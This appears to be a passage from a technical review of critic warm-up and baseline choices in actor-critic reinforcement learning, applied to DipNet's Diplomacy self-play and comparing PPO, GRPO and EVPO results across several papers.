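Pan and colleagues tested the effect on the policy more directly. They trained language models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and FrozenLake, a game about crossing a slippery grid. Without a warm-up, explained variance in Sokoban stayed low for about 150 steps, while the updates were large and the success rate unstable. When they trained only the critic for the first 200 steps, the policy then learned faster and more steadily in both games. Replacing the critic with the average return during the first 25 or 50 steps also helped, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from not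 using a bad critic to train the policy. In a separate test, the policy did worse as they added more noise to a trained critic's predictions, which shows that critic errors can cause poor learning.

Kernbach, Elsheikh and colleagues (2026), in *Actor-Critic Pretraining for Proximal Policy Optimization*, studied a case closer to DipNet's, where the policy first imitates an expert. They used 15 simulated robot tasks and counted all practice steps, including those used to train the critic. Pre-training both the policy and the critic took 30.9% fewer steps on average than pre-training only the policy. In a walking task, the total fell from 190,600 steps to 56,100, of which the critic's warm-up used 49,500. With only the policy pre-trained, performance in two of the tasks shown fell below the expert's early in training, which a warm-up is meant to prevent.

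Three of the 15 tasks didn't benefit, and the worst took 9.2% more steps. The full method also used a modified policy network, so the critic may not account for the whole improvement. Adding that network reduced steps by 22.1% compared with the same method without it.

Smaller comparisons mostly agree:

- In *Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a policy that had learned by imitation started well but quickly declined when its critic was untrained.
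- *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) trained a four-legged robot to climb down obstacles. Pre-training shortened learning by 34.7% for the policy alone, 21.5% for the critic alone and 41.8% for both.
- In *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a language model that learned to use search tools scored about 9 points lower on a question-answering test without a warm-up. Its critic and policy shared most of their weights, so early errors in the critic could damage the policy directly.
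- *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) reports better final results from an image generator after a short warm-up.

In *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026), the new critic learned so quickly that letting it guide the policy during a warm-up lasting 0.5% of training generally improved later performance. A policy therefore doesn't always have to wait for its critic to learn first, especially when the critic's task is easy.

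### Choosing the games for the warm-up

A critic's predictions are only correct for the kind of play it learned from. The main choices of training data are human games, games played by the starting policy, and games played by several policies.

Human games are convenient when the policy has already learned from them, and they include strong play that the policy can't yet produce. But an imitation policy makes mistakes that people don't, so it gets different results from the same position. Kernbach and colleagues therefore fitted their critic to games played by the imitation policy rather than to the expert's results. Collecting these extra games reduced the total number of steps in 12 of their 15 tasks.

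Games played by the starting policy most closely resemble those used in its first updates, but they may contain few examples of good play. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *S3AC*, found this problem in a 35-billion-parameter reasoning model. Only 5.0% of its longest answers were correct before reinforcement learning, compared with 61.8% after 1,600 steps. A critic trained only on early answers therefore had few correct long answers to learn from.

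Shen and colleagues compared such a critic with one trained on answers from policies of different strengths. The second critic predicted better early on, though the gap narrowed as both critics kept learning. The policy trained with it reached an average test score of 80.78, against 79.86 for the other. This difference is small and may not come from the variety of policies, because the mixed set contained 327,680 answers and the other only 65,536. They also didn't systematically repeat the training with different random seeds.

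Mixed data also has a drawback. If a strong policy would earn 8 from a position and a weak one would earn 2, a critic trained equally on both predicts 5, which is wrong for both. A reasonable compromise is to train on mixed games first and finish with games from the starting policy.

In self-play, even a perfect warm-up soon becomes outdated because every update changes how all the players act, so the critic has to learn quickly throughout training. Shen and colleagues gave their critic five times the policy's learning rate and two passes through each batch instead of one. It is unknown whether that would be fast enough for seven copies playing Diplomacy.

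### What DipNet's critic had learned

*No Press Diplomacy* reports that DipNet's critic had learned from human games, so its predictions could be wrong for self-play, where the players and the rewards were different.

People helped one another more effectively than copies of the imitation policy did. In human games with private messages, about 3.4% of all supports went to another power and changed the outcome, compared with 1.1% in human games without messages and 0.75% in games among the copies. Most of the human games had private messages, so a critic trained on all the human games would probably overrate positions where a power depends on its neighbours' help.

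This error could increase or decrease cooperation. If the critic received the previous orders as input, as the policy did, it might have learned that friendly gestures between neighbours predict good results. Training would then have reinforced such gestures even when the copies gave no real help later. This might explain why DipNet gave rivals more support that made no difference, but nobody has tested it.

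The second mismatch is easier to calculate. The critic had learned to predict final rewards, but in self-play the copies were also rewarded for every supply centre they gained. Suppose a power holds c centres now and will hold C in a draw, with all 34 centres owned. Without discounting, its remaining reward is

[(C − c) + C]/2 = C − c/2

A critic that predicts the final reward on its original scale predicts C, which is too high by c/2. In the baseline, this error only adds noise. But DipNet's advantage also included the critic's prediction for 15 steps later, and there the error adds half a point for every centre the power holds at that time.

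Suppose a power grows from 5 centres to 7 within 15 steps but still expects to finish with 8. The true advantage is zero, because the power has only made the same gain earlier. But the reward for the two captures is 1, and the critic predicts 8 both before and after them, so the estimated advantage is +1. At the start of self-play, DipNet's training may therefore have favoured quick captures over support that leads to gains later. This bias should have shrunk as the critic kept learning, but *No Press Diplomacy* doesn't report the critic's explained variance, which would show how quickly.

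Later Diplomacy research also found problems with critics trained on human games. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (2021) describes a search program that evaluated positions more accurately when it played a few phases ahead with an imitation policy before using its critic. The paper's own program used a new critic, trained to predict the old critic's estimate after play had continued for four to eight phases from a position in a human game. This showed that a critic trained on a limited set of human games could be inaccurate even when play continued in a human-like way.

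Bakhtin and colleagues instead trained Diplodocus's value network on self-play games in which a penalty kept the copies close to human play. The network therefore learned to predict outcomes against strong but human-like opponents, which suits an agent meant to play with people. DipNet's critic had to predict the outcomes of games among DipNet's own copies.

### Training without a critic

Another way to avoid a bad critic is to replace it with a group average as the baseline, as Piche and colleagues did with their language models. This needs no warm-up and has no bootstrapping bias, but every action in a game gets the same baseline, so a brilliant order and a blunder in a lost game get the same negative advantage.

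Pan and colleagues compared PPO, which uses a critic, and GRPO, which compares answers to the same task, with EVPO, which switches between the two approaches. EVPO uses the critic when explained variance is positive and the average return otherwise. The table shows each method's best success rate during training.

| Task | PPO | GRPO | EVPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokoban | 31.4% | 15.6% | 60.4% |
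| FrozenLake | 61.1% | 23.4% | 68.4% |
| Online shopping | 25.2% | 14.3% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.3% | 37.9% | 41.6% |

The critic helped most in tasks with many separate decisions, and Diplomacy is more like those tasks than like answering a mathematics question. Pan and colleagues prove that their switch gives advantage estimates at least as steady as those from the better of the two baselines, but this doesn't guarantee a better policy.

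*LE CRITIQUE* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) mixes the two baselines and gives the critic more weight when it predicts returns better. It also shows that a critic can use information hidden from the policy without biasing the update, provided that λ is 1 and the information doesn't depend on the action being judged. Training on Sudoku improved greatly when the critic could see the solution. In Diplomacy, the baseline for one power's orders could use the other six powers' orders from the same turn, because all players choose simultaneously. That could remove some of the noise that makes support hard to learn. The other powers' later orders would not qualify, because they may be responses to the orders being judged.

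### What an accurate critic leaves unchanged

A critic predicts reward under the current rules and policies. If defecting earns more, an accurate critic gives defection a positive advantage, and the own-reward gradient still points away from cooperation. A better critic may even speed up the decline in cooperation by reducing noise in the gradient. Piche and colleagues trained their models without a critic and the models became greedy, so cooperation can decay without critic errors.

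Yang and colleagues saw a related limit in single-agent training. In runs with a smaller model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's improved explained variance from −39 to +0.11, but the policy's reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and rewards mattered more, since a critic can't reveal partial progress that the reward doesn't measure. In self-play, each seat's reward likewise excludes its partner's gains.

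An accurate critic can protect cooperation for as long as the copies return favours. If an ally returns a favour more than 15 steps after DipNet's support order, only the critic's prediction can credit the order for it. An accurate critic would do so, but an untrained one might discourage such support before the policy can benefit from it.

Repeating DipNet's training with a critic fitted to games between the copies could separate these effects. If early critic errors caused the loss of effective support, support should stay higher throughout training than in runs with the original critic. If incentives caused the loss, support might decline more slowly at first but should end up at about the same level.
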